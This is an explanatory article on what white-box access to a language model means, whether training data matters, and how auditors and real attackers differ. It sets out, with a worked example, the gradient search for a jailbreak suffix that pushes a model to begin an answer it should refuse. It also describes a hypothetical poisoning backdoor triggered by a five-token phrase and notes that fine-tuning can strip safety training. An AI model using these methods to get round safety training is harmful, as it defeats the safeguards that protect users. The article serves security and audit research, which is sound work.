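Critics of the definition argued that anything less than full access to the data would compromise reproducibility, transparency and security. The Open Source Initiative replied that requiring full access would limit open-source AI to a niche of systems that developers can train on open data alone. It also rejected the comparison between training data and source code, because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily work from its original data. People who attack a trained model with adversarial examples don't necessarily work from that data either.

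Many open-weight models don't meet even this standard. When volunteers tested a draft of the definition, Llama 2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. Pythia, T5 and an earlier OLMo model passed.

### How gradients help an attacker find a prompt

Gradients are harder to use on text than on images because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can't do the same to a token such as "cat". The usual workaround relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model first converts tokens into. The table of embeddings is part of the weights.

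Suppose an attacker wants the model to answer a request it should refuse. They write the request, add some arbitrary tokens to the end, and choose how the answer should begin, for example with "Certainly, here are the steps". The loss is:

L = −log(probability that the model's answer begins with the chosen words)

The attacker then looks for replacement tokens that lower L. If a token has the embedding e and a possible replacement has the embedding e′, the gradient gives an estimate of the effect:

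change in L ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇ₑL

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a toy model has embeddings of two numbers, the current token's embedding is e = (1, 0), and the gradient is (0.5, −1). Replacing the token with one at (0, 1) changes the embedding by (−1, 1), so it should change the loss by −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −1.5. A token at (1, 0.5) should change the loss by −0.5, and one at (2, 0) by +0.5. The attacker would try (0, 1) because it should lower the loss the most.

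Most K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. If an attacker controls the last 20 tokens of the prompt, there are about 5 million ways to replace a single token and about 10¹⁰⁸ possible endings in all. The attacker can't try every ending, but one gradient calculation estimates the effect of each of the 5 million replacements. The attacker then runs the model on the most promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats.

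The calculation uses only the weights, the request and the opening of the answer, and the attacker supplies the last two. An attacker who wants one ending that works with many requests also needs sample requests, much as someone building a universal perturbation needs sample images, but the attacker can write these requests.

The estimate is often poor because moving from one embedding to another is a large step, and the gradient is accurate only for small ones. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) mentions two alternatives. An attacker can use a smooth approximation of how the model samples text, or adjust the embeddings freely and then convert them back to real tokens. Neither needs the training data, but the attacker must still produce actual text. On images, gradients work so well that white-box methods dominate.

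### What papers call these attacks

In a paper on the robustness of language models, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) define white-box access as complete access to the model and its defenses. They point out that researchers have limited knowledge of the training data even for open-weight models. If "complete access" included that data, researchers could rarely carry out a white-box attack on a current open-weight model, so the definition makes sense only if it leaves the data out.

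Casper and colleagues use "white-box" in the same way. They write that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on an open-source model, then transferred them to the commercial models.

Other security papers have given conflicting labels to an attacker who has everything except the training data, and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) collects examples. Shan and colleagues assume "a basic white box threat model" in which the attacker has the model, its architecture and its weights, but not the training data. Hui and colleagues use the term gray-box for an attacker who knows almost everything except the training data. Co and colleagues include the training data in their white-box definition.

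One argument for the gray-box label is that readers can tell from it that the attacker lacked something. An attack paper on gpt-oss-120b can't show what someone with OpenAI's training data might have achieved. But the label also covers attackers who have the data and not the weights, and they would have to train a surrogate model. Training gpt-oss-120b itself took 2.1 million hours on H100 graphics processors, or about 240 years on a single one.

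### Access for auditors

Casper and colleagues classify the kinds of access that outside testers can have to a company's AI system, and they put training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The table summarizes their scheme. Activations are the numbers that a model's layers produce for an input.

| Access | What the auditor has | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Test questions, hand-written attacks, transfer attacks |
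| Gray-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Attacks guided by that information |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model without copying its weights | Gradient attacks, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | All of the above, and copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Checks on the data and the development process |

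In this scheme, an auditor can have white-box access without being able to evaluate the data, or outside-the-box access without being able to query the model. The de facto category also covers auditors who can use the weights without possessing them. For example, a company could keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors calculate gradients through a controlled interface, and the auditors could still carry out gradient attacks.

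Later in 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argued that black-box access should be the minimum for an informative audit. It describes black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and lists access to the weights or to output probabilities as other forms. It too defines levels of access by what an auditor can do with the model.

Training data helps with auditing. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training sets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor with the data can also look for signs of poisoning, investigate the use of copyrighted work, or check whether test questions leaked into training. These are reasons to give auditors the data, but they don't measure how many more failures auditors find with both the data and the weights than with the weights alone.

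An auditor wants to know what is wrong with a model and why, and whether its developers acted responsibly, while someone crafting adversarial inputs needs only one that works. Finding copyrighted books in a training set may matter a great deal to an auditor, but it doesn't make the model give a wrong answer.

Auditing a model and attacking it can overlap when someone has poisoned the training data. Suppose a poisoner added documents that teach a model to ignore its safety training whenever a prompt contains a certain five-token phrase. With K2-Horizon's vocabulary, there are about 10²⁷ possible five-token phrases. The weights determine which one works, but a gradient search could easily miss it, because the model may behave normally until all five tokens are present. An auditor who wants to report the phrase, or an attacker who wants to use it, could instead search the training data for odd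 phrases that recur in suspicious documents.

In this example, the data could make a working input far easier to find, but only because someone else planted a flaw. An attacker therefore couldn't count on this benefit with an ordinary model.

### What attackers of deployed systems have

Attackers often have less access than research papers give them. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed, between April and July 2023, 271 people who work with AI in industry and asked what people outside the respondents' companies could access. The table shows the most common combinations of access.

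| What outsiders could access | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Queries and the model's answers | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries, without seeing the answers | 7.4% |
| Everything except the weights | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |

Another quarter of respondents left at least one of the relevant questions blank. Overall, 7.7% said outsiders could access their model, and 6.6% said outsiders could access their training data.

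Grosse and colleagues count a system as exposed to white-box evasion if outsiders can access the model and submit inputs, even without access to the training data. By this definition, 4.1% of respondents had exposed systems, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. Requiring access to the training data as well would have cut the white-box figure by roughly half. These numbers are small (1.8% of the sample is five people), but the choice of definition can still change an estimate of how many systems are at risk.

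The survey also found that the attackers who would benefit most from training data rarely have it. Many companies allow fewer than 100 queries or none, while most of the black-box attacks that the survey compares need more. Attackers facing such limits have to rely on surrogate models, which the exact training data would improve. But 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data. Outsiders may still be able to get some of it, because at least 42% of these respondents had used some data from public sources.

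The survey probably understates how many attackers can get useful weights. It covered public access, not leaks. Also, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned models from third parties. If the original model is open-weight, an attacker can download it and use it as a surrogate for the model the company fine-tuned from it, without any of the company's data. If the company runs the original model unchanged, the attacker has the target's weights, though perhaps not the hidden instructions and filters the company added.

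An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer may not need adversarial prompts. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety training. Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the input, and it doesn't require the original training data because the attacker supplies the examples.

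Attackers who could calculate a model's gradients do not necessarily do so. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training set. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

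This sample includes only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. A successful gradient attack could produce such a page.

Expertise can also make gradients unnecessary. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems may also contain much more than one model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, had four layers that mixed machine learning with other methods, and an attacker had to get past all of them. An attacker with the weights of one model, with or without its training data, would know only part of that system.

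Much the same view persists in research on network security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, states that real attackers don't have white-box access to a deployed model's gradients. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that intruders have ever used gradients, so it isn't independent evidence on that point. Its statement about access is reasonable for a private intrusion detector but would be wrong for a service that runs a public language model unchanged.

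Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Evidence would be especially hard to find for open-weight models, because an attacker can do all the calculations on a private copy and send the target only the finished prompt.
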